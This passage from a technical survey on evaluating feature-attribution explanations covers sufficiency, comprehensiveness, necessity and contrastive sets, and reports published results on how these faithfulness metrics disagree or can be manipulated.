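The count is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set of words, which here contains one word. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set for a neural network is NP-complete even with a single fixed set of neutral values. Following a ranking is much faster.

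Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) measured how far rankings can fall short of sets of words found by search, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one gave better sufficiency scores than LIME's ranking in nine of ten comparisons. Their own method, which scored better still, starts from ten random sets, makes small changes to each and keeps the changes that improve the score.

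Sufficiency is not monotonic here either, so the prediction can return and then disappear again. If the ranking is "better", "nothing", "hot", "sausages", the running totals are 1.1, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.3. The prediction returns after the first word, disappears after the second, and is stable only from the fourth. Averages over many texts can hide such reversals. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), for example, sufficiency improves as the model sees more of the top-ranked tokens. Anyone reporting a restoration count should say whether it marks the point where the prediction first returns or the point after which the prediction no longer changes.

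### Masking words in proportion to their importance

Keeping or deleting whole words ignores how important each one is. Two explanations that select the same top words get the same score, even if one weights them equally and the other gives nearly all the weight to one of them. Zhao and Aletras (2023) therefore proposed a soft version of the test in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*.

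A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The soft test keeps each number with a probability equal to the token's importance and sets the others to zero, so a token with an importance of 0.7 keeps about 70% of its numbers. The score again compares the model's confidence before and after this change. No token has to disappear completely, so Zhao and Aletras expect the altered inputs to be closer to the model's training data.

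They compared the two versions by how often each one rates a real explanation above random importance scores for the same text. Across four datasets and five explanation methods, the original version did so 34.9% of the time and the soft version 46.2%. Both figures are below one half. Ties count as failures, which may lower the figures, and some of the explanation methods may be no better than chance. Even so, neither version looks reliable for judging a single explanation.

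Zhao and Aletras also found that there is no ideal number of words to keep. Keeping more words improves scores because the shortened text becomes more like the original. But a long random selection often contains enough information too, so beyond a certain length the test becomes worse at telling real explanations from random ones.

The soft version doesn't require choosing a length, but it also can't count how many words are enough, because it no longer keeps a distinct set of words. Its result also depends on the scale of the importance scores. If every token has an importance of 1, the soft test leaves the text unchanged and gives a perfect score to an explanation that doesn't single out any token. The companion test, which masks the important tokens instead, also gives this explanation a perfect score. Importance scores must therefore be on a common scale before anyone compares them.

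*ReAGent* (2024) adapted the soft test to models that generate text, which predict the next token instead of a class. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) applied the test to six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their explanation method adds a little noise to each token in turn and measures how much the model's confidence falls. They added the soft sufficiency score to its companion score, divided the total by the result for a random explanation, and took the logarithm, so 0 means no better than random. On simple factual prompts, such as one asking which sport LeBron James plays, their method averaged 1.81, and the best of nine other methods averaged 0.59. Attention weights from the last layer averaged −0.04.

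Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also introduced a test called answerability, which comes closer to a count. A second, larger language model is given only the top-ranked half of the words and has to produce the first model's output. This tests whether the words are enough for another model, but not whether they were enough for the first. If the larger model has learned who LeBron James is, it can answer "basketball" from his name alone, whatever the first model relied on.

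### Inputs the model has never seen

A model may do badly on an input with parts missing because it lost information it needed, or simply because the input is unfamiliar, as a film review reduced to three words would be. Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

Their solution, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), removes from the data the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The altered inputs are then familiar to the model. But if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, and it evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it cannot measure how many words a single prediction needed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the procedure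 has a persistent bias related to how blurry the explanations are.

Hase and colleagues don't accept Hooker and colleagues' argument as it stands. They reply that a particular trained model's confidence clearly fell because someone replaced the words, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. In their view, the real problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while the model's response to unfamiliar inputs may reflect something else.

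They illustrate this with a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If the test replaces the word with a mask token, every comparison depends on the model's output for a token that never appeared in the task's training data. That output, and therefore the score, depends largely on the model's starting point and training settings, including random ones.

The way words are removed also affects how much accuracy the model loses. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with a mask token or prevented the network from attending to them. Replacing each removed word's embedding with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using a mask token.

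Their remedy is to train the model on masked inputs from the start. Each training batch contains the original texts and a copy of each with most words removed at random. This lowered average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods.

Training on masked inputs also changed how sufficient the best explanations appeared to be. On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, the sets of words that Hase and colleagues found for the ordinary models had an average score of −0.02, meaning the models were slightly more confident with between 5% and 50% of the words than with all of them. For the models trained on masked inputs, the best sets scored 0.14. Hase and colleagues conclude that it is easier to find sets that make a model very confident when the inputs are unfamiliar to it. The ordinary models' small sufficient sets were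 therefore probably due partly to how those models handle fragments. On the other datasets, the sufficiency scores changed much less.

Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy. If a model is already in use, a version trained on masked inputs is a different model, and its explanations may not apply to the original. Bassan and colleagues also object that random masking doesn't determine which words to mask or how many, and may hide essential ones. Their self-explaining networks instead learn from inputs that keep the words chosen as the explanation. On SNLI, the chosen words made up 39% of the text and preserved the prediction in 95.9% of cases. SIS, applied to an ordinary network, chose 12.7% of the text but preserved the prediction in only 49.3% of cases.

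### Raising the score without changing the explanation

The difference between normal and shortened inputs also allows cheating. Hsia and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), raised models' scores without changing their predictions on normal texts or the explanations for them. Their procedure detects whether an input is a full text or one altered by the benchmark, so it can change only the answers to the altered texts.

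For LIME explanations on a dataset of medical trial reports, the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies, stayed at 58.2. Sufficiency (higher is better) rose from −0.15 to 0.14, and comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the explanation is removed, rose from 0.16 to 0.66. Even random explanations reached a combined score of 0.50 with this procedure, while the best genuine method reached 0.04 without it.

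Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness. For attention-based explanations, sufficiency improved only from −0.15 to −0.08. The sufficiency score may therefore be harder to manipulate than the comprehensiveness score, though the LIME result shows that it can still be manipulated.

The manipulation requires changing the model, so it does not invalidate a score measured on a model that nobody has tuned for the test. It matters more when developers compete on the score or train for it, because a good result may then mean only that the model treats fragments differently from whole texts.

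### When the choice of words gives away the answer

DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate sufficiency scores for models that first select a passage and then classify it. They considered these models faithful by construction because the classifier receives only the selected words, but noted that this assumes the selector and classifier are independent.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, used a method called L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel. L2X trains two networks together. The selector sees the whole image and chooses the pixel, and the predictor sees only that pixel and names the digit. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the entire image.

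No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector identifies the digit and encodes it in the position of the pixel it chooses. It might choose one position for every 3 and another for every 7, and the predictor learns the code. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this kind of training never selects more than one feature. Such a model appears to need only one supporting argument, but the number of selected features is no guide to the evidence it used.

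Retraining a model on the selected pixels, as in ROAR, does not solve the problem because the new model can also learn to infer the label from the pixels' positions. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on images with about half the pixels hidden at random. The positions of the remaining pixels are then unrelated to the label, so the evaluator has to learn from their values. When the evaluator was given only the single pixel L2X selected from each image, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

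They also propose a method, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random selections in the same way. On the digits, its predictor reached 93.8% and the evaluator 86.7%. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. With 1 as the best rank, REAL-X averaged 1.08 and L2X averaged 3.57.

Selectors can also leave out a feature that determines which other evidence is relevant. In one of Jethani and colleagues' examples, the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of dying. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image. The choice of image reveals the troponin result, even though troponin is missing from the explanation.

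EVAL-X can miss a version of this problem. Suppose "hot sausages" is rare in restaurant reviews, and a selector keeps only "better" when "hot sausages" follows "nothing better" but keeps "nothing better" when it does not. An evaluator would usually classify "better" as positive and "nothing better" as negative, so both explanations would pass even though neither includes "hot sausages", the phrase that determined the label. The evaluator is also a separate model, as Hase and colleagues point out, so its result may not describe the model being explained.

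The same concern applies to Bassan and colleagues' self-explaining networks. Keeping about 5 of the 784 pixels in a digit image and randomizing the rest preserved the prediction 99% of the time. Five pixels seem too few to identify a digit by their brightness alone, so the network may be using their positions as a code. An independent evaluator could test this.

### Comparing scores between models

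The spam classifier described earlier starts with a score of 5.8 in favour of "not spam", so it gives that class a probability of 0.997 even with every word deleted. For an ordinary message, an empty explanation therefore has a sufficiency score near 0. For a message the model confidently classifies as spam, an empty explanation has a score near 1. A score near 0 is therefore much easier to achieve for "not spam" than for "spam", and the difficulty can also differ between models with different defaults.

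A correction that Zhao and Aletras adopt from Carton and colleagues (2020) takes the blank input into account. It sets any gain in confidence to zero and then calculates

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (confidence lost with the explanation alone) / (confidence lost with a blank input)

Higher scores are better here. An explanation that preserves all the model's confidence gets 1, and one that does no better than a blank input gets 0. In the sausage sentence, "better" and "hot sausages" both get 1, and "nothing better" gets −0.25. The correction removes the advantage that "better" had gained from leaving out the opposing words, but the score no longer distinguishes "better" from "hot sausages". The score is also undefined if the model loses no confidence on a blank input. Sun notes that Edin and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to normalise the average over several lengths so that it can be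 compared across models and texts.

These corrections adjust the scale, but two models can still react differently to fragments of the input. Hase and colleagues found a large difference on SNLI between two groups of models that had the same architecture and differed only in whether they had trained on masked inputs.

### Do sufficient rationales help a model learn?

If a rationale contains most of what a model needs for its prediction, pointing it out during training might help the model learn. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this idea with rationales marked by people. They used six datasets, on topics such as argument recognition, film-review sentiment and hate speech, and divided some into several versions to make 14 tasks. They trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo.

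For each text, Kamp and colleagues calculated a sufficiency score, which is how much the probability of the correct class fell when the model saw only the words people had marked. They then measured how well a model learned to identify the marked words, and how well a classifier performed when it was penalised during training for attention that differed from the human markings, a method called attention regularisation. They expected low sufficiency scores to go with better results on both.

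The extra training had mixed effects, improving average performance on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. The clearest gain was BERT's in recognising arguments on topics it had not seen in training, where its F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

Sufficiency scores did not reliably predict these gains. For BERT, datasets with lower scores tended to show larger gains, but the correlation of −0.49 was based on six data points and was not statistically significant. The scores also did not correlate with how well models learned to identify the marked words.

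For individual texts, higher sufficiency scores often went with more correct predictions, the reverse of what the researchers expected. On the task where attention regularisation helped BERT most, regularised BERT was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

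Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly measures how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". Part of the pattern also follows from the arithmetic. The score is the probability of the correct class on the full text minus its probability on the marked words. With two classes, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model classified the full text correctly, and a score below −0.5 only if it did not. The highest and lowest scores would therefore coincide with correct and incorrect predictions, respectively, even if the marked words had no special value for learning.

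Several annotators marked the rationale in each text of the hate-speech dataset. In all four models, rationales containing every word that any annotator marked had lower sufficiency scores than rationales containing only the words that all of them marked. Training with the longer rationales also mostly gave better results. Kamp and colleagues take this as a reason to keep words that annotators disagree about. The lower scores alone are weaker evidence for this, because a longer rationale leaves more of the original text in place.

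## Necessity and other tests of faithfulness

An argument is necessary for a prediction if the model would not have made the prediction without it. An argument can be sufficient without being necessary when the prediction has more support than it needs.

For example, a model with a bias of −0.5 and three supporting arguments, A, B and C, worth 1 each, gives a score of 2.5. Any one argument alone gives 0.5, so each is sufficient and the support count is 1. Removing any one leaves 1.5, so none is necessary. Because the arguments are redundant, the class changes only if all three are removed, which leaves −0.5.

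A contrastive set is a set of inputs whose values can be changed so that the prediction changes. In the notation used for guaranteed reasons, S is a contrastive set for f(x) if

f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for some possible z

A guaranteed reason must hold for every z, whereas a contrastive set needs only one z for which the prediction changes. A set of inputs is therefore contrastive exactly when the inputs outside it fail to guarantee the prediction. An input is necessary if it forms a contrastive set by itself, in which case it belongs to every guaranteed reason.

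For a linear model, the smallest contrastive set is easy to find. We add features one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the score most, until their combined drop changes the class. In the example, each argument can lower the score by 1, so we need all three to cancel a score of 2.5. In the sausage sentence, the score is 0.3, so losing either "better" (1.2) or "hot sausages" (0.5) is enough.

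Smallest contrastive sets are often easier to find than smallest reasons. In a decision tree, one can check each path that ends in another class, count how many features would have to change to follow it, and take the lowest count. Bassan and colleagues note that this takes polynomial time, unlike finding a tree's smallest guaranteed reason. For neural networks, finding the smallest contrastive set is NP-hard, and finding the smallest reason is harder still. But Bassan and colleagues show that both problems take polynomial time for additive models in which each feature has a short, fixed list of values.

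### Deleting the explanation

The comprehensiveness score measures necessity by deletion. DeYoung and colleagues proposed it alongside the sufficiency score. In the same notation,

comprehensiveness score = m(x) − m(x without the explanation)

A high score means that removing the explanation lowered the model's confidence, and a negative score means that removing it raised the confidence. The name refers to whether an explanation contains all the evidence, rather than just enough of it. DeYoung and colleagues make the same distinction for passages marked by people. The original annotators of their film reviews had not necessarily marked everything relevant, so the researchers collected fuller annotations for some of them.

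Redundancy makes the two scores diverge. For the model with A, B and C, they are:

| Explanation | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.302 | 0.107 |
| A and B | 0.107 | 0.302 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.547 |

A is enough to produce the predicted class, but deleting it lowers the probability by only 0.107 because B and C remain. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the rest of the input also supports the prediction.

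The scores also diverge on real models. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found that rankings based on attention were slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency. LIME did better than random on both.

Like the sufficiency score, comprehensiveness can be manipulated. The procedure in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* raised comprehensiveness from 0.05 to 0.59 for attention-based explanations of answers to yes-or-no questions.

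### How reasons and contrastive sets determine each other

The minimal guaranteed reasons for a prediction and its minimal contrastive sets determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. Each minimal reason is a minimal "hitting set" of the contrastive sets, meaning it shares at least one member with every contrastive set but would miss at least one set if any member were removed. Likewise, each minimal contrastive set is a minimal hitting set of the reasons.

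To see why, suppose a set of fixed inputs shares no member with some contrastive set. Every input in the contrastive set is then free to change, which can change the prediction, so the fixed inputs do not guarantee it. Conversely, if the fixed inputs do not guarantee the prediction, some change to the other inputs alters it. Those other inputs therefore contain a contrastive set, which shares no member with the fixed inputs.

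Both small examples fit:

- With A, B and C, the only minimal contrastive set contains all three. The smallest way to share a member with it is to pick one, so the minimal reasons are A alone, B alone and C alone.
- In the sausage sentence, switching off p3 ("better") leaves −0.9 and switching off p4 ("hot sausages") leaves −0.2. Each pattern is a contrastive set by itself, so a reason has to include both, and the one minimal reason is the pair.

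If the model also had the opposing pattern "bland", worth −0.6, adding that word to the sentence would change the verdict too. The absence of "bland" would be a third contrastive set, which is why the guaranteed reason needed three members in that case.

The relationship can also reveal a missing explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues use a decision tree for whether someone reads or skips an item. The person skips anything long, and reads a short item if it starts a new thread or if its author is known. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, they give "short" and "new thread" as the only minimal reason. But there are two minimal contrastive sets, the length alone and the thread and author together, because the person still reads the item if only the thread or only the author changes. The minimal reasons must therefore be "short" with "new thread" and "short"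 with "known author". The second is also sufficient, since the person reads every short item by a known author.

Contrastive sets can also be used to prove that a reason is as small as possible. Every reason must include at least one member of each contrastive set, so if a prediction has three contrastive sets and no two share a member, every reason needs at least three members. The search described earlier for the smallest reason relies on the same fact when it turns each counterexample into a requirement.

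*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that an input that appears in no minimal contrastive set appears in no minimal reason either. In the sausage sentence, whether "better" is relevant depends on the units. Deleting the word "better" also removes p1 and leaves a tie at 0, so the verdict stays positive. No other deletion makes "better" matter. The only minimal contrastive sets are the word "hot" and the word "sausages", and the only minimal reason is the two together. "Better" is therefore irrelevant when the units are words, although it is necessary when they are patterns. If the model required a score above 0, deleting "better" would change the verdict, and the minimal reason would contain all three words.

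### Sufficient and necessary at once

A prediction with a small reason may or may not hold when an argument is removed. The prediction supported by A, B and C has a reason of size 1 because any one of them is enough, so it still holds after any two are removed. A prediction with one decisive argument also has a reason of size 1, but it no longer holds if that argument is removed.

A stricter definition would require an explanation to be a set that guarantees the prediction when present and can overturn it when changed. For the sausage patterns, the smallest such set is still "better" and "hot sausages". In the example with A, B and C, the smallest set contains all three, so adding necessity raises its size from one to three. In a majority vote where all five inputs are "yes", the size stays at three, because any three votes guarantee the outcome and changing those three reverses it.

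An account of causation associated with J. L. Mackie and Richard Wright combines necessity and sufficiency in a weaker way. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary member of a sufficient set. Each of A, B and C passes this test because each is sufficient on its own, and removing it leaves the empty set, which is not sufficient. Every member of a subset-minimal reason also passes, so the test identifies which arguments can contribute but does not reduce their number.

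Necessity can also be a matter of degree. Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would disappear without the cause, given that both are present. A guarantees the prediction whenever it is present, but removing it changes the prediction only when B and C are both absent. If A, B and C are each present independently with probability one half, A's probability of necessity is therefore 1/4.

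Another approach is to explain what would be sufficient for a different prediction. A contrastive set shows that changing certain inputs can alter the outcome if the others stay the same, but the others may change too. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore adds a list of inputs that must keep their values to guarantee the new outcome.

Their example is a classifier that answers 1 if x₃ is on, or if x₁ and x₂ are both on. With only x₁ on, it answers 0. Turning on x₃ then guarantees a 1 whatever the other two are, while turning on x₂ guarantees it only as long as x₁ stays on. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva prove that one can find such conditions by computing a guaranteed reason for the changed input. In the sausage sentence, removing "hot sausages" makes the verdict negative, and it stays negative as long as "nothing better" and "nothing"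 remain, whether or not p3 does.

### Testing the explainer on other inputs

All the tests so far examine one explanation at a time. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, instead evaluate an explanation system, meaning a classifier together with the method that explains it. Their example is a classifier that labels a landscape "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". They define two measures, both probabilities over the inputs that the system will meet in practice:

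- Consistency is the chance that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. If the system explains two images by "contains a zebra", both should be labelled "savannah".
- Sufficiency is the chance that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if the system explains that input differently. Any image with a zebra in it should be labelled "savannah", including one that the system explains by "contains a baobab tree".

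The consistency of the whole system equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the label at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs with that explanation. Consistency falls when a method gives the same explanation for opposite predictions.

A method can still achieve perfect consistency by using its explanations as a code for the labels. For example, it could explain every savannah image by "contains grass" and never use that explanation for any other image. A reader could always recover the label from the explanation, but sufficiency would be low because many images of other landscapes also contain grass. The single-pixel explanations of handwritten digits worked in a similar way.

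Sufficiency can also be high when consistency is low. Suppose "better" appears in 100 reviews, 95 of them classified as positive, but the method gives "better" as the explanation for only ten of them, five positive and all five negative. For those five positive reviews, sufficiency is about 0.95 and consistency is only about 0.5.

For anchors, sufficiency in this sense is the same as precision, except that Dasgupta and colleagues measure it on inputs from the population instead of artificially altered inputs. In one example from the Adult census data, raising the required precision from 0.5 to 0.95 produced an anchor with more conditions. Estimated sufficiency rose from 0.95 to 0.98, while the number of test records the anchor applied to fell from 7,438 to 1,690.

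Dasgupta and colleagues also compared four ways of highlighting words for a linear classifier of film reviews:

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All the words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By definition, highlighting every word should score 1 on both measures, because the full text always determines the prediction. The estimate is 0 because no two reviews were identical and the estimator counts an explanation that occurs only once as a failure. This rule probably also explains why highlighting the first word scored below the one half expected from guessing.

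The problem is general. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if explanations never repeat, no finite sample can distinguish a system that scores 1 on both measures from one that scores 0.5. A larger set of supporting arguments is more likely to be sufficient, but also more likely to be unique, which makes its sufficiency harder to check on data.

The results also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors was the most consistent in one group (0.934) and SHAP, which divides a model's score among the features, in the other (0.885).

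### Three tests that choose three different explanations

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The third, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. It is the average squared error in using those numbers to predict how the model's score changes when the input changes.

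The proof uses a model with four on/off features. With all four on, the score is 20. Switching off only feature 1 lowers the score by 12, only feature 2 by 3, only feature 3 by 2, and only feature 4 by 1. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4.

Three explanations assign different numbers to the features. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, only the two features with the highest numbers count.

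| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different explanation first. The explanation with values 12, 3, 2 and 1 matches the individual drops in score exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But it comes last on sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. An explanation that names features 3 and 4 comes first on comprehensiveness, because removing them leaves only features 1 and 2. Dividing all the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing the rankings. Switching a feature on never lowers the score, so the result does not depend on erratic model behavior.

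The disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness depends on features that work together. Feature 1 adds 12 when the other three are on, but almost nothing when only feature 2 is on. In a purely additive model where removed units contribute nothing, the two measures cannot disagree in this way, because both improve as the total contribution of the chosen units rises.

In the sausage sentence, for example, both scores favour "better" over "hot sausages" when the units are patterns. When the units are words, sufficiency still favours "better", but deleting it lowers the probability by only 0.074, because p1 disappears too. Deleting "hot sausages" lowers it by 0.124, so comprehensiveness favours "hot sausages", as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni do.

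Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They call the combination a faithfulness functional and write it as

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, s is the model's score, ν determines the comparisons, ℓ assesses each one and 𝒜 combines the assessments. The three tests in the proof differ as follows:

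| Test | Altered inputs | Response that counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The score changes by the amount the explanation predicts | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the listed features | The score falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the listed features | The score stays high | Single comparison |

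They express eight published tests in this form and sort them into three groups. The first group checks whether an explanation's numbers match changes in the score, the second whether the score depends on the listed features, and the third whether those features are enough to maintain the score without the rest. This form covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes methods that retrain the model, such as ROAR.

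### Earlier attempts to find the best test

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) had noticed such disagreements several years earlier, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. One of their examples is a film review that reads "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations of the model's prediction, LIME's was the worst by the sufficiency score and the best by a deletion test, which removes words in order of importance and records the fraction that must be removed before the predicted class changes. This test is the counterpart of counting how many words restore a prediction, and it gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest contrastive set.

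Chan and colleagues compared six tests by their diagnosticity, which is how often a test gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Nobody knows for certain which explanation is more faithful, so they paired explanations from established methods with random importance scores and assumed that the established methods were very likely to be more faithful. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had higher diagnosticity than the other tests and needed fewer runs of the model. The two tests based on a change in the predicted class did worst.

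This matters for counts of arguments, which also depend on whether the class changes. That signal is coarse, and redundancy can distort it. With A, B and C, the deletion test would have to remove everything before the class changed, so it would give the worst possible score to an explanation that ranked the three arguments correctly.

Although comprehensiveness did better than the other tests, a normalised version rated real explanations above random ones only 39.4% of the time in later experiments by Zhao and Aletras. Their soft version did so 52.9% of the time. Both figures are higher than those for sufficiency, but ties count as failures here too. The tests also gave different results for which explanation methods were best.

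Random scores are no use as a comparison for explanations written in sentences, since random text is not an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead change the facts stored in a language model. One version might have Berlin as the capital of France and another London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. Each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other version, and a good test should distinguish it from that version's own explanation. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on four tasks with two language models, and all seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Tests that gave a graded score did better than those that gave only a pass or fail, which fits Chan and colleagues' result for changes of class.

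### Faulty tests or different claims?

The tests may disagree because some of them are wrong. The diagnosticity results support this explanation, as does the fact that developers can inflate the scores without changing a model's predictions on ordinary texts. On this view, researchers should keep improving the tests until the good ones agree.

Shanklin and colleagues instead argue that a faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but that faithfulness doesn't specify which claim. A list of words could mean "these words were enough" or "the prediction depended on these words", and the list alone doesn't show which is meant. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second, so an explanation can pass one test and fail the other without either test being faulty.

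Their proof is strong evidence that scores can disagree without measurement error, because every score in it is exact. The model with A, B and C is a simpler example, since A is enough but not needed. But an example built to produce a reversal cannot show how often the disagreements researchers find in practice arise because the scores test different claims. Some of those disagreements must have other causes. For example, the original and soft versions of the sufficiency score are both meant to test whether the important words are enough, so when they rank explanations differently, the cause may well be how they remove words.

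Diagnosticity is not neutral between the two readings either. It treats "more faithful" as a single ranking, so a test could score badly because it checks a claim that the explanation method was not designed to support. That can excuse a test that ranks one serious method below another, but it is harder to excuse a test that regularly fails to rank any of them above random numbers.

The two readings are therefore compatible, and they call for different remedies. If two tests of the same claim disagree, at least one needs to be fixed. If they test different claims, someone has to choose which claim the explanation should make. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this choice depends on the explanation's purpose, and they examine it for notices that tell people why a lender refused them credit.

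A support count means only that the listed arguments are enough, so a low comprehensiveness score does not refute it. Readers may still take a list of reasons to mean that the prediction would have been different without them. If so, the explanation should also give a contrastive set. For the model with A, B and C, this means naming all three arguments instead of one.

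## What the smallest sufficient set does and does not show

Explanation methods usually try to find the smallest sufficient set. This assumes that readers understand a short explanation more easily than a long one. It also assumes that removing every unit the prediction doesn't need leaves the units the model used. If both assumptions are true, a set of three units means that the model based its prediction on three reasons.

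Bassan and colleagues note that work on sufficient sets typically assumes the smallest one gives the better interpretation. According to an online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, smaller explanations are generally easier to understand and more plausible to people. The catalogue also lists many ways to measure size, including the depth of a decision tree, the number of features above a relevance threshold, and the number of words in a written explanation or its file size in bytes. "Smaller" therefore has a clear meaning only for explanations of the same type. Even then, shortening an explanation can make it harder to understand, as it did in two of the studies below.

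### Many smallest sets for one prediction

The assumption about the model runs into trouble when a prediction has more support than it needs. In the unanimous majority vote described earlier, every bare majority is a smallest sufficient set. With 2m + 1 voters, the number of these sets is

(2m + 1)! / ((m + 1)! × m!)

This gives 3 sets for three voters, 10 for five, 35 for seven and 126 for nine. Adding two voters makes each set one member larger but more than triples the number of sets, and almost quadruples it when there are many voters. The number of smallest sets therefore grows exponentially with the number of voters, while their size grows linearly.

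Suppose a method explains a five-voter result by naming voters 1, 2 and 3. The explanation is correct and as short as possible, but a reader might conclude that voters 4 and 5 had no influence, when all five had the same influence. The prediction would be the same without voters 4 and 5 only because the other three were there.

Reporting only one set also allows selective explanations. Each voter is missing from four of the ten smallest sets, so someone who wants to omit a particular input can find an equally short explanation without it, unless that input is necessary.

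All the minimal sets together are more informative than any one of them, because they show which inputs are necessary and which are irrelevant. In the five-voter example, every voter is relevant but none is necessary.

### Collecting sets that do not overlap

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a method that can return several sets for one prediction. Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) works in three steps:

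- Mask the features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss leaves the model most confident, until none remain.
- Starting from a blank input, restore the features in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features form the first set.
- Put that set aside and repeat the search on the other features. Stop when those features together no longer reach the threshold.

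The first step continues even after the confidence drops below the threshold, because it can recover later.

When we apply this to the words of the sausage sentence, with a threshold score of 0, the first set is "better" and the second is "hot" with "sausages". Of the remaining words, only "nothing" affects the score, so the search ends. If we use patterns instead of words as the units, the search finds only "better". The remaining patterns, which include "nothing better" and "nothing", bring the total to −0.9, so the search stops before it can try "hot sausages" alone.

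Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from one of the sets makes that set insufficient, and that masking all the sets together changes the decision. The whole collection is therefore also a contrastive set, at least when the change is masking. In one of their examples, a network predicted a positive rating for a beer's aroma, and the review contained three separate sets of words that were each sufficient for that prediction.

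The method looks only for disjoint sets, to keep the search manageable and the number of sets small, so it misses any that overlap a set it has already found. In the five-voter example, it would return three voters and then stop, since the other two are not a majority. A single set in the output therefore does not mean that the prediction has only one minimal set.

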